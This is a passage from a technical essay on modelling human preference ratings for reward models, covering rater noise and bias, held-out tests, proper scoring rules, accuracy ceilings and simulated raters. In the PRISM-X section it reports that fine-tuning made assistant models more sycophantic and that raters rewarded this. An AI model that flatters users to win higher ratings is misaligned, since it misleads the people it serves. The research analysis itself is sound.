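Suppose that raters slip in a random 10% of comparisons and pick the response they like less. A preference probability of $p$ becomes

$$p' = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

| Probability without slips | With slips | Score difference without slips | With slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 |

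Like random choices, slips leave the favoured response ahead, so they do little harm to a scoring function if there are enough labels. But they shrink the score differences, the large ones most, so the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the choices exactly. For example, if raters without slips prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ with probability 0.90 each, the model implies 0.988 for $A$ over $C$. With slips, the three probabilities become 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89. But scores that fit the two values of 0.82 imply 0.95 for $A$ over $C$, so no set of scores fits all three.

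An analyst can solve this by including the slips in the model. Christiano and colleagues do so by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a 5% flip rate because half of the random answers match the real preference. Such a model contains both numbers needed to model the raters: the 0.82, which predicts what they will choose, and the 0.90, which describes what they prefer when they don't slip.

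A shared bias distorts preferences differently from rater noise. Suppose all raters add 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever response is longer. They would then choose the longer of two otherwise tied responses with probability $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$. If they would otherwise have preferred the shorter response with probability 0.55, the bias lowers that probability to 0.45 and reverses the preference. This happens whenever the shorter response's advantage is less than 0.4 in log-odds.

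More labels only increase the model's confidence that the long answer is better. With 100 labels on the tied pair, the 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, so a cautious analyst might still suspect a tie. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 0.59 to 0.61.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

So far we have assumed that every response has one correct score. Many rating tasks may have no such score, because the question is vague or two answers are both defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks *indeterminate*. They study language models that rate text in place of people, but their account of human ratings applies equally to the data used to train a reward model.

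In their account, each rater has a *stable response set*, meaning all the options that they would consistently call reasonable if they took care. A rater who finds $A$ and $B$ equally good has the set $\{A, B\}$. On the day, the rater may make a mistake and arrive at a different set. Then, if the task allows only one answer, the rater has to pick one option from the set. Write $\theta^*$ for the share of raters with each stable set, $E$ for the probabilities of mistaking one set for another, and $F$ for the probabilities of picking each option from a given set. The shares of raters who choose each option are

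$$O = F E\,\theta^*.$$

This separates the variation due to rater error ($E$), forcing a choice ($F$), and real differences in how people understand the item ($\theta^*$).

Even if nobody makes mistakes, two different groups of raters could produce the invented item on which 60 of 100 chose the longer answer. In the first group, 30% of raters find only the longer answer reasonable, 30% find only the shorter one reasonable, and 40% would accept either. If three quarters of those who would accept either pick the longer answer, its share is $0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.60$. In the second group, 60% firmly prefer the longer answer and 40% firmly prefer the shorter. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced choices determine $\theta^*$ only if the task has an option for every response set. This task would need a third button for "either", with an instruction to press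 it whenever both answers are reasonable.

The equation assumes that raters who share a stable set are equally likely to make each mistake on a given item, and that raters who arrive at the same set choose from it in the same way. A few careless raters break the first assumption. The second fails if some undecided raters always click on the left option and others pick the longer one. Guerdan and colleagues make these assumptions for simplicity, and an analyst with rater identifiers could relax them.

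Guerdan and colleagues then simulated human ratings to see which rating problems matter most when choosing among AI judges. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change they tested. A task with an option for every response set needed only one rating per item to do as well as a forced choice with three. Rater error did surprisingly little harm to the choice of judge, even at a rate of 30%, because errors in the human ratings make all the AI judges look worse together, which mostly preserves their ranking, whereas forced choices can shift human and AI ratings in different directions. But in the same simulations, rater error could badly distort estimates of how common a property such as toxicity is.

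They also tried five language models on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody knows how many of the raters who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% would have, the usual method of counting matches with the majority picks Claude Sonnet 3.5, which agrees with the raters' population on 55% of decisions about what to filter out, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. At 20% or below, Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the best choice. The only evidence for 30% comes from the language models' answers, which ranged from 4% to 44%. So the experiment shows that a missing option can change the result, but not that it did so here. Asking similar raters to mark every reasonable option would settle whether it did.

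### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

In the mixed model, $\mu_i$ and $b_i$ appear only as a sum. Suppose that in one world long answers deserve 5 extra points and raters are unbiased, while in another they deserve no extra points but raters add 5 anyway. The ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do their averages, the agreement between raters and the retest results. We therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone which world we are in.

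High agreement doesn't rule out error either. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, a study of courtroom judges, takes from the book the point that noise implies error, but judgments can also be wrong without it. If all raters favour long answers by the same amount, that bias causes no disagreement. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, add that the standard agreement measures were designed for random human errors. Random errors lower agreement because they differ when people repeat the task, while systematic errors recur each time.

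Noise can also hide a model's systematic errors. Elangovan and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Across one dataset, the people agreed with each other at 0.70 and the model agreed with their majority at 0.72, so the model looked as good as a person. On the 58% of items where the people were unanimous, the model agreed with them at only 0.83. Comparing this with the people's score of 1.00 somewhat overstates the model's problem, because choosing unanimous items guarantees the people that score, and a new person might also have missed some of the items. Still, the model's errors on those items are hard to attribute to disagreement among the raters.

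An analyst therefore needs a standard from outside the ratings to call something a bias. Some standards are easy to find. Almost nobody thinks a response is better because it appears on the right of the screen, so if the order is random and raters choose the right-hand response 55% of the time, that is a bias by a standard they would probably accept. For factual questions, the analyst can check the facts. In the 60% example, the analyst could point out the error in the longer answer and ask the same raters to choose again. If most of them switch, their first choices were biased relative to their own better-informed judgment.

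Length bias is harder to identify because longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them may be partly justified. An analyst has to separate useful detail from padding before calling any of that preference bias. Experts can help, but they may share the crowdworkers' bias or have different tastes. Jha's comparison of crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref showed that the two groups differ, but attributing the difference to crowdworker bias assumes that the experts' judgments are the standard.

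A model of the raters doesn't need this standard to make predictions, because it only has to estimate the sum $\mu_i + b_i$. The standard is necessary for identifying which part of the prediction is a mistake, or for removing that part before training a policy.

### Could working conditions bias raters?

The same psychological effect can produce noise or bias. Wahid and colleagues note that the result depends on whether people share the effect. One rater's bad day produces occasion noise, which other raters' good days will roughly balance. If most raters work under the same strain for months, their judgments can all shift in the same direction.

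Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that this may have happened in the data used to train AI assistants. Their hypothesis is that people who spend long periods with distressing material come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user immediately, over ones that soon turn to advice or professional help. They call the result *rater-state bias*. If a fraction $f$ of ratings come from raters in this state, and the state shifts the preference probability by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

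$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

In one of their illustrations, a fifth of ratings shift by 0.15, so a tie becomes a 0.53 preference for the comforting response, and the reward model scores that response 0.12 higher. Training a policy can magnify this small difference. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has strength $\lambda$, the ideal trained policy multiplies the odds of the comforting response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is a factor of 3.3 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

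Shared conditions may also make raters at one company resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. This sample is only as informative as about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of 0.03, but it makes the shift much harder to measure, and an analyst who treated the raters as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

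None of these numbers are measurements, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't present them as such. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, and we know much less about the people who compare AI responses. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that companies keep private. Stable preferences over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

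They also plan a pilot study with public models. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three successive training stages of one model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure how quickly and strongly the responses validate the user. The pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable, but it could not show that raters' working conditions caused any difference, since developers might have wanted a warmer assistant. An experiment that varied what raters saw before they judged the same response pairs would be much more informative, though deliberately upsetting people raises ethical problems.

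If rater-state bias exists, the usual test of a reward model won't detect it. Developers check whether the model predicts choices kept out of training, but those choices normally come from the same workforce as the training data. A model that has learned the bias will therefore predict them better than one that hasn't.

### Are stable differences between raters errors?

People disagree about whether level differences and stable pattern differences are errors. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means "unwanted variability", and that he mainly has in mind an organisation that wants to decide "with one voice". A company that filters harmful requests fits this description. If whether a request passes depends on which rater happens to see it, the company has good reason to treat all 308 points of variance in the example as noise.

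On the other view, raters give their own opinions, and the company should learn how those opinions differ. Elangovan and colleagues write that variation in human labels can be "a feature rather than a bug", especially for questions about perception or taste. Kahneman agrees that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, but one letter-writer in *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, thought Kahneman still leaned too far towards everyone reaching the same decision. If a minority of raters dislike an answer about religion for considered reasons, a pooled model reflects their view only as a slightly smaller score difference, the same effect as a few people clicking the wrong button.

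Much of this dispute goes away once we say what the ratings are meant to estimate. If the goal is to predict what one particular rater will say next time, only the occasion variance of 144 is noise, and the model should learn the stable differences between raters. If the goal is to estimate the average view of a population, those stable differences matter only because a small sample might include too many generous or unusual raters. If there is supposed to be a single correct verdict, all the variation is error. An organisation still has to choose which of these it wants, and statistics can't settle that choice because it is about whose judgment should count.

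A rater can consistently differ from others for reasons other than their values, such as misreading the instructions every time. Someone who gives every response 10 points less than other people may be harder to please, or may just think of 60 as a good score. Asking the rater to choose between responses is a partial check, because if the difference disappears, it probably came from how they use the scale. If it persists in these comparisons, and also after clearer instructions and corrected facts, it is much more likely to reflect the rater's values.

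### Adjusting for each rater's scale

An analyst who wants to keep the stable differences has to estimate them from the few ratings that each person gives. Raj (2026), in *PEBS* (short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), does this without retraining the reward model. For each rater $j$, the method fits a straight line from the model's score $r$ to the rater's own score:

$$s = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{error}.$$

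The offset $\beta_j$ reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ reflects how strongly their ratings respond to the model's score. With few ratings these estimates are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each of them towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate.

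In the 100-point example, the variance between raters' levels is 64, and the other noise in each rating has a variance of 244. Suppose a rater's first five scores average 10 points above what the population would give. Then $V_j = 244/5 = 48.8$ and the weight is 0.57, so the best guess is that the rater is 5.7 points more generous than average. If the average is still 10 points high after twenty ratings, the guess rises to 8.4.

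Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings not used in the fit. The typical error, measured as root mean squared error on the 100-point scale, was as follows:

| Adjustment | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The improvement over a single line is 8.6%, with a 95% interval of 7.6% to 9.4%. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones, the improvement was 7.6%, so the differences between raters lasted at least until the later ratings. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the improvement was 9.7%. The method needs about five ratings per person to beat the single line, and with three it does worse than the single line.

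Most of the gain on PRISM comes from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduces the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for adjusting only the slopes. The gain from offsets appears even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores to remove their information, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their rating of any response. So PEBS mainly corrects level noise, which pairwise comparisons already cancel.

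That limits what the method can do for a model of choices. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the line keeps their responses in the same order, so the model picks the same winner in each pair. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the method. The predicted probabilities can still change. Their average loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, though the loss for the median pair barely changed. The slopes seem a more likely explanation for the gain than the unusual rater offsets Raj links it to, because an offset cancels when one person compares two responses.

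Raj describes these differences in scale as a form of pluralism that AI training should respect. The results do show that the differences are specific to individuals. Of six background characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. But a lasting offset could come from a rater's values or a habit of using the top of the scale, and PRISM has no shared items or planned retests that would help separate the two.

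The method improved predictions for 72% of raters but made them worse for 28%. Predictions for raters with few ratings move furthest towards the average, which is a problem if these raters come from groups that are already underrepresented in the data and really do judge differently. The average also contains any bias the raters share.

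## Predicting judgments the model has not seen

Predicting the choices in its training data is weak evidence that a reward model captures human judgment, because a model with billions of parameters can memorise them. Analysts therefore hold some judgments out of training and test the model on those. The meaning of a good result depends on which judgments they held out.

Suppose an analyst has all hundred choices on the invented 60% item, fits the model to ninety of them and tests it on the other ten. The model can do as well as possible by memorizing that about 60% of raters chose the longer answer to this question, without having learned anything about length or accuracy. To find out whether it has learned more than that, the analyst has to hold out whole groups of judgments.

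| Held out | What good predictions show | What could still explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Some judgments of familiar items | The model fits these items | Memory of each item |
| Every judgment by some raters | The fit carries over to other people from the same pool | Memory of each item |
| Every judgment on some prompts | The model has learned something about responses in general | Habits of the AI systems that wrote them |
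| A whole type of prompt, such as medical questions | The lessons carry over to another subject | Habits of the AI systems again |
| Every response from some AI systems | The model can handle a writer it has never met | A cue that old and new systems share, such as length |

Holding out a prompt requires holding out every pair of responses to it. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, and a model trained on raters' preferences for $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ can use them to predict the choice between $A$ and $C$. The last row matters most to anyone who plans to train a policy on the reward model's scores, because training keeps changing the policy into a new system whose responses no rater has seen.

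Research on synthetic speech shows how much the choice of held-out data can matter. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested automatic quality scores against listeners' choices between two clips of the same sentence. On a collection of clips from four commercial systems with 18 voices, a model given only the identities of the two voices, and no audio, predicted choices as well as a model given the full set of acoustic features. They therefore kept every clip of some voices out of the fitting. They also held out whole collections. A model fitted to one collection of older, flawed speech reached 90% accuracy on another such collection, but accuracy between two collections of clean modern speech was only 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

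### Scoring a probability

Accuracy, the usual measure on public benchmarks, is the share of choices in which the rater picked the response the model scored higher. It depends only on which side of 0.50 the model's probability falls, so outputs of 0.60 and 0.95 on the 60% item give the same accuracy.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater chose that response and 0 otherwise. If the true preference probability is $p$, the expected score is

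$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The model's output does not affect $p(1-p)$, and the other term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model gets the best expected score by outputting the true preference probability. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. Log loss, which engineers already use to fit reward models, is also strictly proper. The Brier score ranks the outputs for the 60% item in the same order as log loss, with expected scores of 0.24 for an output of 0.60, 0.25 for 0.50 and 0.36 for 0.95.

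Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a rater picks a response to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the Brier score adds 0.98 and log loss adds 4.6. At 0.001, the Brier score hardly changes, but log loss adds 6.9. Raters sometimes click the wrong button, so a few slips can decide which of two models has the lower log loss. This is partly fair, since a model that outputs 0.999 for people who slip one time in twenty is overconfident. Both scores are still worth reporting.

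An analyst can check calibration even with one choice per pair by grouping predictions of similar size. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the mean prediction in each group and the share of raters who chose the favoured response. A low error is necessary but far from sufficient for a model of the raters. If the order of the responses is random, a model that outputs 0.50 for every pair is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict which response raters will choose.

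When several people judged each pair, the analyst can compare each output directly with the observed share. But sampling noise in a share from $n$ raters adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the squared error. With five raters and $p = 0.60$, a perfect model would seem to miss by about 22 percentage points on a typical pair.

### How accurate could a model be?

Raters disagree, so no model can predict all their choices. For a pooled model, which gives the same output whoever is judging, we can work out the limit. Let $d = |2p-1|$ for each pair, so that $d$ is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree. The best a pooled model can do is to pick the more popular response every time, and it is then right with probability $(1+d)/2$. Two raters chosen at random make the same choice with probability

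$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1+d^2}{2}.$$

Averaging over all pairs gives the rate $A$ at which two raters agree and the ceiling $C$ on the model's accuracy:

$$A = \frac{1+E[d^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1+E[d]}{2}.$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, and so $A \le C$. An average of squares is also at least the square of the average, so $E[d] \le \sqrt{E[d^2]} = \sqrt{2A-1}$. Putting these together,

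$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two raters agree 65% of the time, the ceiling for real data will fall between 65% and 77.4%. It would be 65% if raters were unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 77.4% if every pair split 77.4 to 22.6.

The rate at which human raters agree with each other is a lower bound on the best agreement a model could achieve with them, although people often treat it as the maximum. A model can match raters 70% of the time when they match each other 65% of the time, without being superhuman. This is possible because the model always predicts the more popular response, while each rater is sometimes in the minority.

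The Brier score is easier to interpret here. Its lowest possible average is $E[p(1-p)]$, and because $p(1-p) = (1-d^2)/4$, this equals

$$\frac{1-E[d^2]}{4} = \frac{1-A}{2}.$$

When two raters agree on 65% of pairs, the best possible Brier score is 0.175, however the disagreement is distributed across pairs. Two raters per pair, drawn at random from the population, are therefore enough to estimate the best possible Brier score, but only enough to give a range for the best possible accuracy. A dataset with one choice per pair can't be used to estimate either.

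### Ceilings that came out too high

An easy mistake is to compare raters with a majority that includes their own vote. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had professional designers compare posters, logos and other designs from four image generators, with five designers judging each pair. The paper reports a ceiling of 0.741, described as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so the majority can include the designer's own vote. Five people flipping coins would score 0.6875 on average by this formula.

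Their published vote splits are enough to redo the calculation. Removing one designer's vote from the winning side of a 3–2 split leaves a 2–2 tie among the other four, and removing one from the losing side leaves a 3–1 majority for the design that designer voted against. If a tie counts as half right, the average for such pairs is 0.30.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Designer counted in the panel | Designer left out |
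|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| Five coin-flippers | | 0.688 | 0.500 |

The same splits imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting one designer's choice is between 57.6% and 69.5%.

The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of validation pairs, which they describe as about 13 points short of the human ceiling. But the corrected human figure is 60.2%, so the model is roughly as good as a designer. It may still be well below what is possible, because the majority of five people varies less than one person's vote. If each person had a 0.695 probability of preferring the more popular design in every pair, a model that always picked that design would match the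 majority 83% of the time.

The model was right on 65.3% of unanimous pairs and 60.2% of pairs that split 3–2. A model that had learned what designers like should do much better on the unanimous pairs. Overlap between the training and validation data might explain the small gap, since Zhu and colleagues don't describe how they separated the two. Nine existing systems that weren't trained on these designers' judgments scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, including one trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images.

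Asonitis and colleagues calculated their human ceiling in a similar way and added another source of error. Fifteen listeners judged each pair of clips from the commercial systems. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of listeners agreed with it. If all fifteen had chosen at random, an average of 60.5% would have agreed with the majority across all pairs. That figure rises to 70% when only pairs with at least ten votes on one side are kept, and to 76% when eleven are required. Asonitis and colleagues don't report their cut-off for a clear majority, but if it was eleven votes, their result is about what listeners with no preference would produce.

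They also ran a better check, which gave a very different result. They split the fifteen listeners at random into two halves, and the two majorities picked the same clip only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for an older collection with audible flaws. If we treat each half as a single rater, the bounds above put the ceiling for predicting a half-panel's verdict between 53% and 62%. The best single quality score was right on 52.8% of pairs. Most of the gap between that and 76.4% arose because the listeners barely shared a preference, not because the score failed.

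### Predicting a particular rater

The pooled ceiling does not apply to an individual model, which takes the rater's identity as input. If every rater on the 60% item has a firm view, an individual model could predict every judgment correctly, while a pooled model could be right only 60% of the time. An individual model's accuracy is limited by how consistently each person judges.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested models of individual judgment on ten public datasets, in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. A network uses 10–20 of a person's judgments to estimate how heavily that person weighs a few shared dimensions, then predicts the rest. It was tested only on people who were not in the training data. In one dataset, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that those that seemed similar in personality were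 close together. The average of other people's arrangements correlated 0.295 with a person's remaining trials, and the individual model's predictions correlated 0.338.

With gains this small, an error in the baseline can change the conclusion. Higashi notes that including the predicted person in the population average would have made that average look about 0.03 more accurate than it was. The person's own judgments would have been used to predict themselves, as in the panel of five designers. Most of the improvement from 0.295 to 0.338 could have vanished, and the reader would have concluded that individual differences hardly matter.

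The 0.338 was also higher than the correlation of 0.309 between two parts of the person's own data. That correlation is another lower bound on the best achievable correlation that people mistake for an upper bound. Both parts contain noise, and the model reduces the noise by using what other people did. By the standard formula for noisy measurements, someone who knew a person's stable view exactly could reach a correlation of up to about $\sqrt{0.309} = 0.56$.

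The benefit of knowing the rater varied widely. For artworks, 100 ratings from a person raised the correlation by 0.123. Some people preferred abstract art and others figurative art, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population average. But when 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated a subset of the same artworks, the gain was only 0.028. How much a pooled model misses therefore depends partly on who the raters are, so a good result with one group may not hold for another.

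### How cognitive scientists test a predictive model

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on them, keeping 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. On the choices of those held-out participants, Centaur's log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means that Centaur assigned a probability of about 0.64, on geometric average, to the choices people made, compared with 0.57 for the psychologists' models.

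Then they changed the tasks. One test took a decision problem from the training data and changed its story from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had two options in training. A third used logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
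| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Few evaluations of reward models go this far. An equivalent test would be to fit a reward model on one kind of prompt and response, then change the wording, the number of responses on the screen and finally the subject, and report the log loss after each change.

Centaur's critics mostly accept its predictions but dispute what they mean. When researchers removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the psychologists' models. Someone who understood the task should have done much worse without the instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same worry. Centaur could be relying on the participant's earlier behavior, which is all included in the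 text, because people tend to repeat themselves. Researchers could run the same test on a reward model. If hiding the prompt barely changes how well the model predicts raters' choices, it can't be relying much on whether the response answers the question.

Another objection concerns behaviour that the model generates by itself. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur through three tasks, feeding its own choices back in, and found that its behaviour resembled people's. Musslick (2025) reports instead that the behaviour Centaur generates diverges systematically from human data, even though it predicts human choices well. Both can be true because in a prediction test the model is given the person's real history before each choice, which keeps correcting it. When it generates a whole sequence, its early mistakes become part of the history for its later choices.

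Jeffery Bowers and colleagues also ran their own tests on Centaur, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes its short-term memory and reaction times as considerably different from a person's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the dataset but disputes the claim that the model contributes to a theory of the mind. A paramorphic model in Hoffman's sense only has to give the right outputs, so these objections don't count against Centaur as one. The shortcut does count against it, because a model that relies on a shortcut will give wrong outputs as soon as the shortcut stops working.

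Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, present a more recent model, Chiron, which reads some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing and predicts their other answers. On new people in 25 familiar domains, Chiron was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the best of four comparison models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On four domains left out of the prediction training, its lead over the best comparison model shrank from 9.7 points to 2.1, with scores of 39.1% and 37.0%. Ye and colleagues score individual predictions only by accuracy and report no human ceiling, so it is unclear how close 52.2% is to the limit.

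Chiron also generates groups of imaginary participants, which helps test whether a model can describe the spread of opinion in a population. Ye and colleagues compared simulated and real results for 15 experiments that were not used in training. They measured each effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. Chiron's error averaged 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the three leading general models. Those models' imaginary participants were too similar, which made the spread too small and the effects too large, and this can happen even when a model gets the average answer right.

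### Simulated raters and the people they imitate

PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM, makes the comparison with actual users of AI assistants. Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned two versions of Llama on the 2023 PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a code for each individual. In 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked with both versions, the ordinary Llama, and a Llama whose instructions described the participant. Participants didn't know which model was which. In each of four conversations, they picked a favourite from the opening responses, chatted for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated all four models.

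| Model | Favourite opening response | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

After training on the 2023 ratings, Llama could thus still predict, to some degree, what the same people liked two years later. Most of the benefit came from pooled ratings, and knowing the individual added about 1.5 points. Most participants (92%) also agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave still described their view. But nobody rated the same responses again, so we can't tell from this study how stable individual ratings are over two years.

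Some of the preference that carried over was for longer responses. The fine-tuned models' opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary Llama, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Controlling for length considerably weakened the pooled model's advantage, but the individual model's advantage remained significant. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and participants gave sycophantic conversations higher ratings.

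Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details, values and written preferences and asked it to play that person. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the conversations that the real person had held. In another, it held its own conversations and ranked those. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

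| Compared with the person's own ranking | Kendall's $\tau$ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row compares the ranking implied by each person's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same session. Kirk and colleagues call this agreement a ceiling, but it is only a rough one. Both measures contain noise, so a perfect predictor could score higher, and a person who came back a week later might well score lower. The simulated users still score far below it.

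Estimates of the four models' overall strengths from simulated and human rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o judged the human conversations and 0.98 when it judged conversations it had held itself. This is partly because GPT-4o's position bias cancelled out in the averages. When it ranked its own conversations, the model listed first came top 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2%, whereas people slightly favoured the last position, at 28.6%. The order was random, so the bias had little effect on averages over 1,855 trials, but it distorted the individual rankings. A high correlation is also easy to get with only four models, so it isn't evidence that a simulator can predict a particular rater's judgments.

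Simulated users were also more sycophantic than real users, averaging 3.41 against 1.18 on a ten-point scale of flattery and easy agreement. When real users became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to become more sycophantic in its next turn, but with simulated users it tended to become less so. Musslick found the same weakness in Centaur's generated behaviour, and this weakness explains why GPT-4o did worse with its own conversations than with the person's.

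GPT-4o is now an old model, and it worked from only a short description of each person. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that better methods exist. Their result is evidence against the common practice of prompting a chatbot to play a rater, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained on that rater's choices.

### Training a judge to predict the split

A proper score can be used to train a model's probabilities as well as test them. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take two responses and output the probability that raters would prefer the second. These models don't score each response separately, so they don't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which fails when raters make mistakes.

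They tried two kinds of training data at the same total cost. In one, each of 5,000 pairs had ten votes, and the judge learned to write the share of votes as its answer. In the other, each of 50,000 pairs had a single vote $y$, either 0 or 1. Here the judge wrote a probability $q$, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with

$$1-(q-y)^2.$$

A single vote doesn't show what share of votes a response would get. But by the Brier calculation above, the expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the preference probability, so a judge that sees enough similar pairs should learn to write 0.60 for a response when 60% of votes favor it.

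They then compared the judges' probabilities with the split of ten votes on each of 1,000 new pairs. The table gives the mean squared error for judges built from two small open models.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's own probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning on ten-vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 0.089 |

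Rescaling, usually called *temperature scaling*, divides the model's log-odds by one number chosen on separate data. This never changes which response the model favours, so its agreement with the majority stayed the same. Rescaling alone produced about four fifths of the total improvement for Gemma and two thirds for Qwen, and on Gemma its calibration error was slightly lower than that of the best trained judge. A developer who only wants better probabilities from an existing judge should probably try it first. Reinforcement learning also improved the choices, raising Gemma's agreement with the majority from 80.7% to 87.1%.

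Even the best judge had a mean squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Noise in a ten-vote share can account for at most 0.025 of that 0.076.

Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are a better use of a budget than fewer pairs with ten. Their comparison changed the training method along with the data, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The conclusion is plausible for training, where errors in single votes average out over similar pairs. It doesn't extend to testing, because the analyst still needs several votes on a pair to know the right probability.

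The larger problem is that nearly all the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues asked to judge each pair as a randomly chosen persona. Their experiment shows that a small model can learn the distribution of another model's votes. Given how poorly GPT-4o imitated individual people in PRISM-X, we can't assume that those votes split as human votes would. Li and colleagues also tested one judge against human labels from the PandaLM dataset, and it agreed with 73.2% of them, more than GPT-4 did. But this measures only accuracy, and a judge could be that accurate with badly wrong probabilities. Datasets that keep several people's choices on each pair, as MultiPref does, would let researchers compare a judge's probabilities with how human votes split.

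## Checking whether known preferences can be recovered

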